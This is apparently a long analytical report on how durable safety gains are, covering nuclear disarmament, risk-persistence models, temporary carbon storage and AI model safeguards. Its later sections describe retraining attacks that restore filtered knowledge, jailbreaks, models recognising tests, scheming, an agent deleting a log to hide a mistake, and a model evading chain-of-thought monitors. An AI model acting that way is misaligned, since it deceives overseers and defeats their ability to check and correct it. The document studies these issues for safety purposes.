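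South Africa kept the uranium from its nuclear weapons programme. According to Albright's *Highly Enriched Uranium Inventories in South Africa* (2015), the programme ended with 385 kilograms in seven bomb cores, averaging 55 kilograms each. Six were for finished bombs and one was extra. Engineers melted the cores into plain metal, and a research reactor near Pretoria later used some of the country's enriched uranium as fuel and to make medical isotopes. Albright estimates that the total stock at the end of 2014 was still 700 to 750 kilograms. Much of this had already been in the reactor, but 220 to 250 kilograms was unused and enriched to 80 or 90 per cent, enough for four bombs of the old design.

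According to Bloomberg's *South Africa Still Owns Highly Enriched Uranium, Netwerk24 Says* (2024), the country's energy minister confirmed that it still had a stockpile of the uranium. This material still needs guarding, although the bombs no longer do, and the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies (2019) describes a secured vault under 24-hour IAEA surveillance.

The programme's staff lost their careers. Cliff and colleagues report that a few of them helped the network of A. Q. Khan, a Pakistani engineer who sold nuclear technology on the black market, to develop its centrifuges, but found no sign that South African weapon designs had leaked. Dispersing a team makes it harder for the original country to rearm, but may help another country to start. After the Soviet Union collapsed, the United States tried to prevent this by funding civilian work for former weapons scientists.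 Disarmament can therefore create a new need for continuing effort, such as keeping the people it puts out of work in other jobs.

Libya, one of Khan's customers, bought centrifuge parts and weapon design documents, but the documents were of little use without people who had the tacit knowledge. Libya told the IAEA that nobody in the country was competent to evaluate the designs.

### The spectrum of irreversibility

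Ritchie takes the spectrum of irreversibility from Cliff and colleagues, who suggest that "unarmed" may describe a state without nuclear weapons better than "disarmed". *The Balance of Confidence and Feasibility in Irreversible Nuclear Disarmament*, from the VCDNP, a research centre in Vienna, lists willingness to endure an international backlash among the things a state would need to rearm.

Their scale has five levels, each of which adds to the one before:

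1. The state dismantles all its warheads and stops producing uranium and plutonium for weapons.
2. It also destroys the shaped cores, known as pits.
3. It destroys its stocks of highly enriched uranium and plutonium, and inspectors monitor all its nuclear facilities.
4. It eliminates the plants that enrich uranium or separate plutonium from used fuel.
5. It gives up every other nuclear facility, including power reactors.

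South Africa's uranium keeps it from reaching level three of this scale, but the country has already taken the step that level four adds. Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor's *South Africa* lists no enrichment or reprocessing plants there. Cliff and colleagues say that a state need not take every step in order.

The order matters less than what the state would lack if it tried to rearm. Closing an enrichment plant makes little difference if a country already has enough enriched uranium, as does closing a factory for bomb cores if it has spare cores. South Africa could make a few bombs without an enrichment plant, but would need one to build more. Losing the plants therefore limits the size of a future arsenal more than it delays the first bomb.

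Hazards need upkeep too. North Korea disabled parts of its Yongbyon nuclear complex under an international agreement, but during a dispute in 2008 its technicians reinstalled the disabled reprocessing equipment within two to three weeks. The fuel factory was harder to restart, partly because equipment there had decayed through years of neglect during an earlier freeze. That decay was a bigger obstacle to a restart than some of the deliberate measures.

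On the scale, inspections do not substitute for destruction. Cliff and colleagues argue that verification can deter a state from rearming, because others may respond if they catch it early, but that verification cannot physically stop it. Measurements of CFC-11 likewise worked only because governments acted on them.

### What "meanings" add

The five levels concern what a state can do. Ritchie also asks what keeps a weapons programme going, and identifies four elements. He takes materials, competencies and meanings from work on social practices by Elizabeth Shove and her colleagues, and adds institutions himself. The United States in the 1990s provides examples of each:

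- **Materials** are the objects and buildings. Closing the Rocky Flats plant, which made bomb cores, stopped production of one warhead, and officials estimated that relocating the lost capabilities would take at least 12 years.
- **Competencies** are skills and know-how. The weapons laboratories struggled to recruit and keep experts.
- **Meanings** are what people believe the weapons are for and whether they consider them legitimate. The collapse of the Soviet Union removed the main reason that Americans had given for a large arsenal.
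- **Institutions** are organisations and established ways of working. Senior officials paid nuclear policy less attention, and officers had less reason to choose a nuclear career.

When the links between these elements break, the elements may disappear, lie dormant or become part of something else. Ritchie borrows a distinction between weak decline, in which a technology goes out of use but everything needed to revive it remains, and strong decline, in which too much has been lost to revive it easily.

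American nuclear testing seems to have moved from weak towards strong decline despite efforts to preserve the ability to test. A 1993 presidential directive required the government to be able to test within 24 to 36 months. Staff held exercises and kept a list of retired experts. But a 2021 report from the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory concluded that the country would struggle to meet the deadline. It quoted a former Los Alamos official who thought that testing would have to be "reinvented, not simply resumed".

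This is evidence that keeping an unused capability ready is difficult. It is weaker evidence about disarmament, because the United States kept its weapons and spent heavily to repair the rest of the system. Ritchie calls his analysis speculative.

Of the four elements, meanings add the most to the spectrum, because they shape a state's intent to rearm. Japan has more than eight tonnes of separated plutonium on its territory, enough for about a thousand bombs, as well as enrichment technology and skilled engineers. A scale based only on capacity would rate Japan far closer to a bomb than South Africa, but Japan has not built one. Two likely reasons are the memory of Hiroshima and Nagasaki and American protection, though that protection could end.

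It is hard to measure what nuclear weapons mean to a state, and anyone can explain a state's restraint by saying that it no longer wants them. Actions that involve some sacrifice are better evidence. South Africa has joined the nuclear test ban treaty and the treaty banning nuclear weapons in Africa, and it has accepted additional IAEA inspections. But it originally had reasons to disarm that required no moral conversion. Cliff and colleagues note that military leaders had never wanted the bombs much, that threats from neighbouring countries had subsided and that the outgoing government did not want to leave the weapons to its successor.

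Attitudes can also change faster than a country can build an enrichment plant, since a new threat could make nuclear weapons seem necessary within months. Ritchie thinks stigma offers the strongest protection against this, and compares nuclear weapons to slavery, which a country like Britain would find very hard to make legitimate again. The comparison is imperfect because several powerful governments still treat nuclear weapons as legitimate and essential to their security.

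*Staying the Course* (Pretorius, 2024) finds that South African policymakers understand irreversible disarmament as taking uranium out of military use and placing it under international safeguards. They would give up the uranium, and the right to enrich more, only if the nuclear-armed states took similar steps. A country can therefore reject nuclear weapons and still have political reasons to keep the material for making them.

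An assessment of what it would take to rebuild a hazard should therefore cover motives as well as equipment and skill. A lower price was enough motive for the Chinese foam makers. South Africa would probably need a serious new military threat before it considered removing its uranium from the vault.

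## Putting numbers on durability

People have stronger motives to reverse some gains than others. A simple model can represent this difference as the chance each year that somebody reverses each gain. The total risk a measure averts is then the risk it removes each year multiplied by the number of years it is likely to last.

### Expected years of protection

Suppose a danger has a chance r of causing a catastrophe each year, and a measure removes a fraction f of that risk. While the measure works, it lowers the annual chance of catastrophe by r × f. If r is 0.1 per cent and f is 50 per cent, the reduction is 0.05 percentage points.

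The lapse rate, λ, is the chance per year of losing a gain that still holds. If the rate is constant, the chance that the gain survives for t years is e^(−λt), where e is about 2.718. With a lapse rate of 5 per cent, a gain has a 61 per cent chance of surviving for 10 years and an 8 per cent chance of surviving for 50. Adding up these chances over a period of T years gives the expected years of protection:

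expected years = (1 − e^(−λT)) ÷ λ

The total risk averted is then approximately r × f × expected years. A gain that never lapses protects people for all T years. Over a very long period the formula approaches 1/λ, so a barrier with a lapse rate of 5 per cent a year gives 20 years of protection on average, even if the period is much longer.

Hazard removal needs a different formula, because a destroyed hazard does not return on the day somebody decides to rebuild it. Suppose such decisions arrive at a rate of μ (mu) a year and rebuilding takes R years. The hazard cannot return in the first R years, even if somebody decides to rebuild it immediately. At any later time t, it is still absent if nobody had decided to rebuild it by t − R. Adding up the chances again gives:

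expected years = R + (1 − e^(−μ(T − R))) ÷ μ

This holds when T is longer than R. If the rebuild time is longer than the whole period, the removal protects people throughout.

### An invented example

The table compares four gains over 50 years. Each initially halves a risk of 0.1 per cent a year, and all the figures are invented.

| | Expected years of protection | Risk averted, in percentage points |
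|---|---|---|
| Permanent gain | 50 | 2.5 |
| Hazard removal (μ = 1/30, R = 5) | 28 | 1.4 |
| Barrier (λ = 5%) | 18 | 0.9 |
| Gain that halves every year | 1.4 | 0.07 |

In the second row, somebody decides to rebuild the hazard once every 30 years on average, and rebuilding takes five years. The last row could describe a customs check that smugglers quickly learn to evade. λ in that row is 0.69, because e^(−0.69) is about one half.

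Adding up yearly risks overstates the totals, since a catastrophe in one year makes the risk in later years irrelevant. The exact figure for the permanent gain is 2.4 points. The error is small here but would matter if the yearly risk were several per cent.

In the model, a permanent measure can also be much weaker than a less durable one and still avert as much harm. Permanently removing 18 per cent of the risk would match the barrier that removes half, and permanently removing 1.4 per cent would match the gain that halves every year.

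Removing a hazard can protect people for less time than a barrier does. If someone wanted the hazard back once every five years on average and could rebuild it in one year, destroying it would give only about six years of protection, a third of what the barrier gives. Illegal CFC-11 production resembled this case.

Motive matters more than rebuild time in the table's example of removal. Doubling the rebuild time to ten years raises the expected protection from 28 years to 32, while halving the frequency of decisions to rebuild raises it to 37. In practice the two are linked, since a government may decide against rebuilding if it would take ten years. A long rebuild time also gives other countries a chance to intervene, which the formula leaves out.

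The choice of period also affects the comparison. The barrier is worth 37 per cent of a permanent gain over 50 years but only 10 per cent over 200 years, because the permanent gain continues to reduce risk long after the barrier has probably lapsed.

### Dangers that pass quickly

The example treats the danger as a state risk, which continues at the same level every year. In the next table, the same total risk, 5 per cent, instead comes from a transition and is spread evenly over three years. The table gives each gain's value as a share of a permanent gain's value.

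| | Risk spread over 50 years | Risk in the next three years | Risk in three years, starting 20 years from now |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hazard removal | 57% | 100% | 58% |
| Barrier | 37% | 93% | 34% |
| Gain that halves every year | 3% | 42% | Almost 0% |

Durability matters greatly for the state risk and much less for a short transition that starts now. The gain that halves every year keeps 42 per cent of a permanent gain's value in the transition, compared with 3 per cent for the state risk. In the transition, a measure's initial strength can therefore matter more than how long it lasts. A measure that removed 90 per cent of the risk at first and faded at this rate would avert more of the transition risk than a permanent measure that removed 30 per cent. Against the state risk, the permanent measure would avert more than ten times as much.

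In the last column, the transition comes later. By then the quickly fading gain has gone, and the barrier is worth about as much as it was against the state risk. People who can predict when a transition will start could introduce a temporary measure just before it. Otherwise, they need a measure that will still be working whenever the danger arrives.

### Persistence in models of existential risk

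An existential risk is one that could cause human extinction or permanently ruin humanity's prospects. Researchers who model the value of reducing such risks usually call durability "persistence", and their conclusions depend heavily on what they assume about it.

The philosopher Toby Ord proposed a simple model in which every century has the same value, v, and the same risk of extinction, r. The expected value of the future is then v(1 − r)/r. If r is 20 per cent, the future is worth only four centuries like this one, because humanity is unlikely to survive for long. Reducing the risk by a fraction f for one century is worth f × v, whatever the value of r. When r is higher, the same fractional reduction removes more risk, but the future it protects is worth proportionally less, so the two effects cancel out.

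Another philosopher, David Thorstad, used extensions of this model to argue that a high estimate of existential risk often weakens the case for working on it. Making the reduction permanent helps less than one might expect. If the risk is 20 per cent a century, cutting it by a tenth, to 18 per cent, is worth 0.1 centuries of value if the cut lasts one century and about 0.56 if it lasts for every future century.

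Reducing this century's risk becomes very valuable only if the risk later falls. Suppose the risk stays at 20 per cent a century for two centuries and then drops to 0.01 per cent a century. Reducing this century's risk by a tenth is then worth 160 centuries, because survivors can expect a long future. If the dangerous period lasts 50 centuries instead, the same reduction is again worth about 0.1 centuries. Thorstad therefore argues that anyone who thinks the risk is high and that reducing it has enormous value needs good reasons to expect a short dangerous period followed by a very safe one. He found the non-AI arguments for expecting this too weak, and left the question about AI open.

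Critics object that such models assume a constant risk. With a constant yearly risk of 1 in 10,000, humanity would have almost no chance of surviving another million years. Anyone unsure of the long-run risk should give some weight to much lower risks, and those possibilities contribute most of the future's expected value. This objection weakens Thorstad's conclusion, but it still depends on the risk eventually becoming very low.

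Both Ord's model and most of Thorstad's calculations assume that a measure works for exactly one century. Muñoz Morán, in *The Value of Existential Risk Mitigation*, lets the effect last for any number of years. In one of his examples, the risk of extinction is 0.22 per cent a year for a century and 0.01 per cent a year afterwards, in a world that can last 10,000 years at most. Halving the risk for only five years is worth 28.6 years of value. The simple formula gives nearly the same answer. The measure averts about 0.56 percentage points of risk, and the future is worth about 5,117 years:

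0.0022 × 0.5 × 5 × 5,117 ≈ 28

Five years of protection are therefore worth much more than five years of value, because they improve the chance of reaching the safer period.

Muñoz Morán also compares measures that last between one and 2,000 years. The table shows his results when each year of human existence has the same value. In each column, a measure that lasts five years has a value of 1.

| Years the measure lasts | Risk stays constant | Risk is high at first, then falls |
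|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1 | 1 |
| 50 | 9.5 | 10 |
| 500 | 61 | 23 |
| 2,000 | 89 | 35 |

Extending a measure from 5 years to 50 multiplies its value by about ten, whether the risk stays constant or falls. Extending it from 50 years to 500 multiplies its value by more than six if the risk stays constant, but by little more than two if the risk falls, because the danger is then small for most of the 500 years. Even with constant risk, the increase is less than tenfold because humanity may not survive to benefit from the later centuries of protection.

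Muñoz Morán suspects that few measures last more than 50 years. He expects political and technological change to weaken them, and thinks that measures that reduce risk greatly and for a long time are rare. He presents this as a hypothesis for others to test. Freitas-Groff's finding that close referendums still affect state policies a century later is some evidence against his hypothesis, although a law can stay in force without still reducing risk.

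Michael Dickens, who writes about existential risk, makes a similar argument about treaties. He expects them to break down eventually, and thinks the effects of most present efforts to reduce existential risk will fade over the next few decades. He concludes that people might do more good by building institutions that keep working on the problem. He reasons that halving a risk adds more time when the risk is already low. Permanently reducing the risk from 50 to 25 per cent a century extends humanity's expected future from two centuries to four, and halving the risk again extends that future to eight.

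Dickens was only about 60 per cent confident that most efforts have temporary effects, and he called the belief more intuitive than empirical. He also accepted that the balance depends on when the danger comes. Ord estimates the risk at about one in six this century and about the same for all later centuries combined. Dickens agreed that, on those figures, reducing the risk this century is almost certainly the better investment. A catastrophe now would destroy the new institutions too. Even without one, the institutions would be barriers that later generations had to fund and staff, so their value would depend on their own lapse rate.

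### The price of temporary carbon storage

Climate economists face a similar problem when a company pays to store carbon in a forest that may later burn or be cut down. They need to know how much temporary storage is worth compared with permanent storage.

The simplest method divides the years of storage by 100, so storing a tonne for 50 years counts as half a tonne stored permanently. Groom and Venmans (2024), in *The Social Value of Temporary Carbon Removals and Delayed Emissions*, report that other physical methods give 42 or 59 per cent for the same storage. They criticise these methods for ignoring everything that happens after 100 years, and for often giving a project the same value whether it covers the first 50 years or the last 50.

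Their own method values temporary storage by the damage it prevents. Removing a tonne for 50 years is equivalent to removing it permanently and then emitting another tonne 50 years later. The value of the temporary removal is therefore the cost of emitting a tonne today minus the cost, in today's money, of emitting one in 50 years.

Suppose, for illustration, that a tonne emitted today does $100 of damage and one emitted in 50 years does $180. At a discount rate of 2 per cent a year, the later damage is worth about $67 today, so a removal that lasts 50 years is worth about $33. This agrees with a rule of thumb in the University of Exeter's *Researchers calculate economic value of temporary carbon reduction*, under which a company that emits a tonne now and permanently removes it in 50 years would pay 33 per cent of today's carbon price.

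Temporary carbon storage always has positive value because the planet stays slightly cooler while the carbon is stored. Critics reply that a single temporary removal cannot change long-term temperatures, so no amount of temporary storage is equivalent to permanent storage. Groom and Venmans treat this as the special case of their approach in which people care only about the distant future. The disagreement is partly about what the policy is for. Thirty years of cooling helps farmers during those years, but it does little for a coastal city that will flood if the planet is still too warm in 2200.

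### Gains that would have come anyway

A forest project may also achieve little because the owner would have kept the trees without payment. *The social value of offsets* (Groom and Venmans, 2023) reduces the value of a carbon offset for this possibility as well as for the risk that the storage fails. According to Groom and Venmans, one study found that only 10 per cent of tropical forest credits represented carbon savings that would not otherwise have happened, and another found 90 per cent for projects in Uganda.

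The same problem affects any claim about how long somebody's work makes a difference. In Muñoz Morán's example, a measure reduces risk for ten years, but someone else would have taken the same step in year five, so it is unclear how many of those years the first person should count. The philosopher Christian Tarsney, in *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism*, uses the term "complement persistence" for how long the world would have stayed in the worse state without the action.

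In Tarsney's model, an action stops making a difference when something undoes the gain or would have produced it anyway. He assumes that these events together arrive at a constant rate λ, so the chance that the action still makes a difference falls over time as e^(−λt). In the invented example, if the barrier lapses at 5 per cent a year and somebody else would have built it at 5 per cent a year, the combined rate is 10 per cent, and the expected years of difference fall from 18 to about 10. The people behind the barrier are just as safe as before, but less of their safety is due to its builders.

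The lapse rate can change over time. In Freitas-Groff's data, many narrowly rejected policies passed within a few decades, and after that the gap between them and the policies that had narrowly passed shrank much more slowly. A single lapse rate based on the early decades would therefore underestimate how long the remaining differences last.

### Lapse rates in practice

Tarsney calls the rate at which actions stop mattering the most consequential number in his main model and the hardest to estimate. The same is true of λ, since researchers have rarely measured how often safeguards lapse. Even a record with no lapses leaves λ uncertain. If ten safeguards each had a lapse rate of 3 per cent a year, there would still be about a one in 20 chance that none would lapse in ten years. Over 50 years, a safeguard with that lapse rate would give 26 years of protection on average, compared with 50 if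 it never lapsed.

Someone unsure of the rate should calculate the expected years of protection for each possible rate and then average the results. If λ is equally likely to be 1 or 20 per cent, the expected protection over 50 years is 39 years at the lower rate and 5 at the higher, which average to 22. Using the average rate of 10.5 per cent would give only about 9 years, because that calculation leaves out the chance that the gain is very durable.

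The formulas also assume that safeguards are as likely to lapse in quiet years as in dangerous ones, but governments are more likely to leave treaties, divert money and ignore inspectors during a crisis. Suppose the risk is 0.05 per cent in each of nine quiet years and 0.55 per cent in one crisis year, and that a barrier halves the risk but fails for one of the ten years. If the failure comes at random, the barrier averts on average 90 per cent as much risk as a perfectly reliable one. If it always comes in the crisis year, the barrier averts only 45 per cent as much.

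Repair can make a barrier much more valuable than the basic formula indicates. The barrier calculation assumed that nobody restored it after it lapsed. If repairs took five years on average, the barrier would work for about 41 of the 50 years instead of 18, and would provide more protection than the hazard removal in the example. Protective knowledge helps make such repairs possible, as with measles vaccination. In a three-year transition, however, repairs that take five years on average would usually come too late.

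## Safety built into and around AI models

Developers of AI models also rely on barriers that they keep repairing. A language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, first learns to predict the next word in an enormous amount of text. It picks up facts and skills during this stage, called pretraining. The resulting weights, or parameters, are a large set of numbers that determine how the model responds. Developers then train it further on smaller sets of examples to make it useful and well behaved.

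The hazard may be harmful behaviour by the model itself or a capability that somebody could misuse, such as detailed knowledge of dangerous viruses. The table applies the three questions about durability to the main technical safeguards.

| | What was destroyed? | What must be kept up? | What would bring the hazard back? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaving dangerous text out of training | Nothing, but the model never gains most of the capability | Nothing for that model, new filtering for the next | Supplying the missing text |
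| Unlearning, which tries to delete knowledge after training | Little, on present evidence | Checks after any further training | A modest amount of retraining |
| Training a model to refuse | Nothing | More training as people find ways round it | A request that gets past it |
| Filters on requests and answers | Nothing | Computers, staff and updates | Switching the filters off |
| Monitoring | Nothing | Reviewers, and reasoning they can read | Reasoning they cannot read |

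### Leaving dangerous text out of training

Keeping dangerous material out of the training text is the closest equivalent to hazard removal. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues tested this in *Deep Ignorance* (2025) by training several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters and about 550 billion tokens (words or parts of words) of training text. They left one model's text unfiltered. To filter the text for the others, they compiled a list of key terms from documents on biology that could help a weapons programme.

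The strictest filter dropped every document that contained at least two of these terms, which removed about 8 per cent of documents in the main stage of training and 9 per cent in a shorter final stage. In the final stage, a milder version passed the suspect documents to a small AI model that classified them in context, and dropped only about 5 per cent. Filtering used less than 1 per cent of the computing power needed for training.

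The team then tested the models on public multiple-choice questions related to biological weapons. The questions are harmless but stand in for more dangerous knowledge. Always choosing the longest answer gets 46 per cent of them right, so the team removed questions that other models could answer from the choices alone. It also used a harder format in which the model could not compare the answers. In that format, the filtered models did about as well as guessing. Filtering did not lower their scores in unrelated subjects.

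Next, the team tried to restore the knowledge by retraining the models on about 300 million tokens of the kind of text that had been filtered out, in up to 10,000 steps. The filtered models withstood more than ten times as much retraining as models protected by the best methods applied after pretraining. O'Brien and colleagues admit that this is not much retraining in absolute terms. It took about 17 hours, and anyone able to do it could probably continue longer. The team expects good text to be harder to obtain than computing power. The text they used came from a set of data and tests that cost more than $200,000 to create.

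The protection failed when the team supplied the missing material along with the question. In a test of 1,000 questions based on summaries of biology papers, the filtered models answered well when they were given the relevant summary, because they could still read and reason. A chatbot that searches the web might find such material by itself. O'Brien and colleagues reply that a person could use the same search engine, so the model would add little. That is less reassuring if the person could find a paper but not understand it without help.

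Filtering dangerous text out of a model's training data comes close to hazard removal for that model, since nobody has to guard knowledge the model lacks. But the text still exists, and another developer may train on it. Filtering, like a decision not to produce plutonium, therefore works only if people keep making the same choice.

Filtering whole documents is also imprecise, because it discards harmless text and can miss a dangerous sentence on an otherwise harmless page. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, removed individual tokens instead. They used medicine as a stand-in for a dangerous subject and trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters.

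Filtering worked better on larger models. The largest model trained with tokens removed predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with 1/7,000 of the computing power. Removing whole documents instead was less effective, equivalent to cutting computing power by a factor of about 30. The model with tokens removed scored close to chance on two sets of medical exam questions. It lost a little ability in biology and showed no detectable loss in more distant subjects.

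These models are very small by current standards, and the trend may not continue. Rathi and Radford warn that a sufficiently capable model might learn a dangerous skill from the few passages the filter misses, or from examples in a user's request. They also trained their filter on labels from AI models far more capable than the ones they were building, which a company building the world's most capable model could not do.

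Filtering seems to suit some hazards better than others. Earlier researchers who filtered out toxic text found that their models were sometimes easier to push into harmful behaviour. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that filtering works better on precise scientific facts because these come from a small share of documents, which a developer can leave out, whereas a tendency to be abusive or to go along with harmful requests does not depend on particular facts. If they are right, filtering can limit what a model knows about viruses but will do less to make it honest. Rathi and Radford, however, suspect that filtering out stories about misbehaving AI would help, but they did not test this.

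### Trying to delete knowledge afterwards

Unlearning is an attempt to remove knowledge from a model that already has it. Developers can aim it at one subject without repeating the expensive first stage of training. Rathi and Radford compared filtering with a leading unlearning method, which trains a model further so that forbidden subjects produce random activity inside it.

Before retraining, the unlearned model was much worse at medical text than the filtered ones, but it began to recover almost immediately when Rathi and Radford retrained the models on medical text. At the largest size, it needed only a thirteenth as much text to return to normal as the model whose training data had individual tokens removed. Larger models needed proportionally less retraining under both methods, but unlearning's protection weakened faster as size increased.

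Unlearning resembles removing the fuses from artillery shells and storing them in the next building, because much of the knowledge seems to remain in the model's weights. O'Brien and colleagues cite earlier research which found that further training usually adds a thin "wrapper" over a model's capabilities and leaves them intact.

Protection added after pretraining can also disappear by accident. O'Brien's team retrained some models on ordinary encyclopedia articles, much as a company might adapt a model to its own documents. One safeguard they tested, circuit breaking, disrupts a model's internal processing of dangerous subjects. It quickly stopped working during this retraining. The filtered models still lacked the dangerous knowledge.

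Circuit breaking helped in a different way, by stopping models from using dangerous material supplied with a question. Combining it with filtering gave the best protection overall, but none of the defences tested withstood an attack that combined retraining with supplied material.

### Refusals, filters and monitors

Refusal training leaves dangerous knowledge in place and teaches the model not to share it. In a common method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rate a model's answers and developers train it to produce more answers like the ones people prefer. Developers also collect requests that have tricked the model and train it to handle them properly. Attackers keep finding new tricks, so Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the *International AI Safety Report*, call this a game of "cat and mouse". One project gathered more than 60,000 successful attacks on leading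 models.

Filters are separate programs that check what users send and what the model returns. Bengio and colleagues consider them very effective against accidental harm and misuse, but the filters use extra computing power and some attacks get past them.

Monitoring means looking for signs of trouble while a model is in use. Companies can watch how customers behave, measure activity inside the model or read its chain of thought, the reasoning that many models write out before they answer. For example, a monitor might raise an alarm if an AI agent, a system that carries out tasks by itself, wrote that it planned to delete a log to hide a mistake. Companies can also require a person to approve an agent's decisions, but people tend to trust agents too much and cannot keep up with very fast ones.

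Determined people can get round or remove all of these safeguards.

Developers have to renew a model's safeguards for every new model. Refusal training changes the weights of one model, so a successor pretrained from scratch starts without it. Engineers can reuse a filter, but they have to check it against the new model's capabilities. A filter designed for short conversations may miss harm that an agent spreads over a long task. Monitors need similar checks, since a new model may write out its reasoning differently.

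Testing has to start again too, and it has become less reliable. Bengio and colleagues report that models now distinguish tests from real use more often, so a dangerous capability could go undetected before release. If a model behaves well only because it recognises a test, the test cannot reveal that its safeguards don't work.

A developer can fail each time it renews its safeguards for a new model. If it gets them right for 95 per cent of new models, the chance of succeeding ten times in a row is about 60 per cent. At 99 per cent, the chance is about 90 per cent. How often these barriers lapse therefore depends partly on how often the developer replaces its models.

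### Models that anyone can download

A company that runs a model on its own servers can repair a safeguard for all its users at once, but the maker of an open-weight model cannot, because people run their own copies. The maker can publish a safer version, but users decide whether to adopt it and whether to use filters and monitors, and the maker cannot see what they do. Websites can take down a dangerous model, which stops many casual users, but anyone who has saved a copy can keep using it and share it.

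Safeguards on an open-weight model therefore have to last without upkeep for as long as somebody has a copy. This makes data filtering especially valuable, because every copy lacks the knowledge that was filtered out. OpenAI used some tamper-resistance techniques when it released two open-weight models in August 2025. According to Bengio and colleagues, OpenAI also retrained versions of them for harmful purposes and reported that these did not reach its threshold for high capability.

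That test is useful evidence, but it covers only the methods and data that OpenAI tried in 2025. An attacker in 2030 can use the same weights and may have better methods and data. The danger also extends to recent capabilities, since the best open-weight models are less than a year behind the best closed ones.

Theft would have much the same effect on a closed model. A thief who took the weights could run the model without the company's filters and monitors, but the model would still lack whatever its makers had kept out of training. Bengio and colleagues knew of no confirmed public case of such theft by December 2025.

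### When the model becomes more capable

A safeguard can work as well as before and still leave people in more danger if the model it protects can do more damage. Suppose a filter stops 99 per cent of harmful requests, and a new model can do ten times as much damage with each one that gets through. The same filter now leaves ten times as much risk. To keep the risk the same, engineers would have to improve the filter until it stopped 99.9 per cent.

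OpenAI's cybersecurity ratings suggest how quickly capability can rise. Its safety policy rates a model High if it could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and Critical if it could open unprecedented ones. The *GPT‑5.3‑Codex System Card* describes OpenAI's February 2026 launch of the first model it treated as High in cybersecurity. About seven months later, GPT-6 Astra became the company's first model to reach Critical. Forkast reports that Astra can find unknown flaws in well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without human guidance. The February rating was a precaution and OpenAI sets both levels itself, so the interval only roughly measures how fast the danger grew.

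Astra also weakened one barrier. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* quotes a "substantial decrease" in OpenAI's measure of how well monitors can follow a model's chain of thought. Gizmodo points out that a 2025 paper, whose authors included several OpenAI researchers, had already called this kind of monitoring valuable but "fragile".

Forkast attributes the change to a design called recurrent depth, in which a model runs information through the same layers of calculation several times. The model can then do more of its work without writing anything down. Some experts interviewed by Fortune (2026) were less concerned about Astra itself than about other companies copying the design and extending it until people could not read a model's reasoning at all.

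Astra also has more control over its own chain of thought than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. On a test of this ability, Astra scored 60.9 per cent and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 16.1 per cent. A model that can shape its reasoning on request might also be able to leave out the signs that a monitor looks for, though Forkast calls the higher score an improvement.

OpenAI accepts that models like Astra could evade its monitors under adversarial conditions. The evidence comes largely from tests in which staff instructed the model to try, so it is stronger evidence of what Astra can do when told to than of what it does unprompted. The tests showed no sign that Astra was hiding its reasoning inside ordinary-looking text, which suggests that it can evade monitors mainly on tasks that need little reasoning.

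### Safety work that carries over

Greater capability can also make safety training more effective. OpenAI reports that Astra was less likely overall than GPT-5.6 Sol to violate security and safety restrictions, even though it is more capable and harder to monitor.

Rathi and Radford's experiments offer an independent reason for some optimism. After refusal training, a model with medical tokens removed from its training data refused medical questions about twice as often as an unfiltered one, with no notable increase in refusals of ordinary requests. Rathi and Radford had expected that a model might need to know about a subject to refuse questions about it. Larger filtered models were also better than small ones at telling medical text from other text. The likely reason is that a model can easily separate familiar material from unfamiliar. But the filtered model struggled to distinguish one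 medical field from another, so filtering would not help a developer who wanted a model to discuss some medical fields and refuse others.

Training methods have improved as well. By developers' own figures, the success rate of one common kind of attack fell across models released between May 2024 and August 2025, although Bengio and colleagues still consider it relatively high. OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for deception, trained models to reason about written safety rules before acting. They reported that this cut scheming, in which a model secretly pursues its own aims, from over 10 per cent to under 1 per cent (cited in Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026, *Clear, Compelling Arguments*).

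These methods are protective knowledge. O'Brien's team published its filtering code, so other developers can start from a working method, though they must still filter their own text.

It is hard to say how much better methods offset the growing danger. A lower violation rate measures a model's usual behaviour, but an attacker may need to succeed only once. The comparison between Astra and its predecessor also comes from OpenAI's own tests. When a model's reasoning is harder to read, it is also harder to know whether the model behaved well in a test because its training worked or because it recognised the test.

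### Eliminating a hazard and reducing its risk

A safety case uses evidence to argue, step by step, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Britain's nuclear industry formally introduced safety cases in 1965, and the AI companies Anthropic and Google DeepMind now include them in their safety policies. Feakins and colleagues argue that safety cases for AI usually start too late, when developers have already finished a model. The developers then test it and argue that it is safe because they found no dangerous behaviour. An aircraft engine, by contrast, is safe because engineers made careful decisions throughout its development, and the final tests are only part of the evidence.

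Feakins and colleagues recommend an order of work that resembles the hierarchy of controls. Developers should first try to eliminate a hazard. If they cannot, they should make harm less likely or less severe. They should then record the remaining (residual) risk, and a named person or organisation should decide whether to accept it. In British practice, that decision depends on whether reducing the risk further would cost grossly more than it is worth.

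Feakins and colleagues give the example of a model that could help somebody make chemical or biological weapons because its training text covered the relevant science. They say that developers cannot completely design the hazard out, because there is too much text. Developers therefore add training from human feedback, and then further safety training for the harmful requests that still succeed. Human feedback can also make a model flatter its users, so somebody has to decide whether to accept that new risk.

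O'Brien's results suggest that developers could do more at the first step than this example assumes, since filtering took little compute and resisted tampering. But filtering doesn't count as eliminating the hazard, because the filtered models could still use dangerous material when someone supplied it.

The distinction also affects how long a safety case stays valid. Some cases rest on the claim that a model is unable to do something dangerous. O'Brien and colleagues think that resistance to many kinds of tampering would be good evidence for such a claim. The claim can hold for years if nobody retrains the model or gives it new information or tools. Other cases rest on the claim that safeguards will prevent misuse, which is true only while the safeguards withstand attempts to defeat them.

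Some AI researchers doubt that safety cases help. Ryan Greenblatt argues that they worsen developers' reasoning, and that developers should concentrate on collecting evidence about risks. Feakins and colleagues agree that a document written only to confirm a decision is "paper safety". But they reply that preparing a proper safety case involves gathering evidence about risks throughout development, and that developers should keep revising the case until they withdraw the system from use. The developer of an open-weight model can also keep revising its safety case, but cannot withdraw the copies other people have.

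## AI safety gains in access limits, rules, repaired software and research

Keeping a model closed limits access to its dangerous skills only until another developer releases an open-weight model with the same skills. The length of that delay depends on how far open models lag behind closed ones.

### The lag between closed and open models

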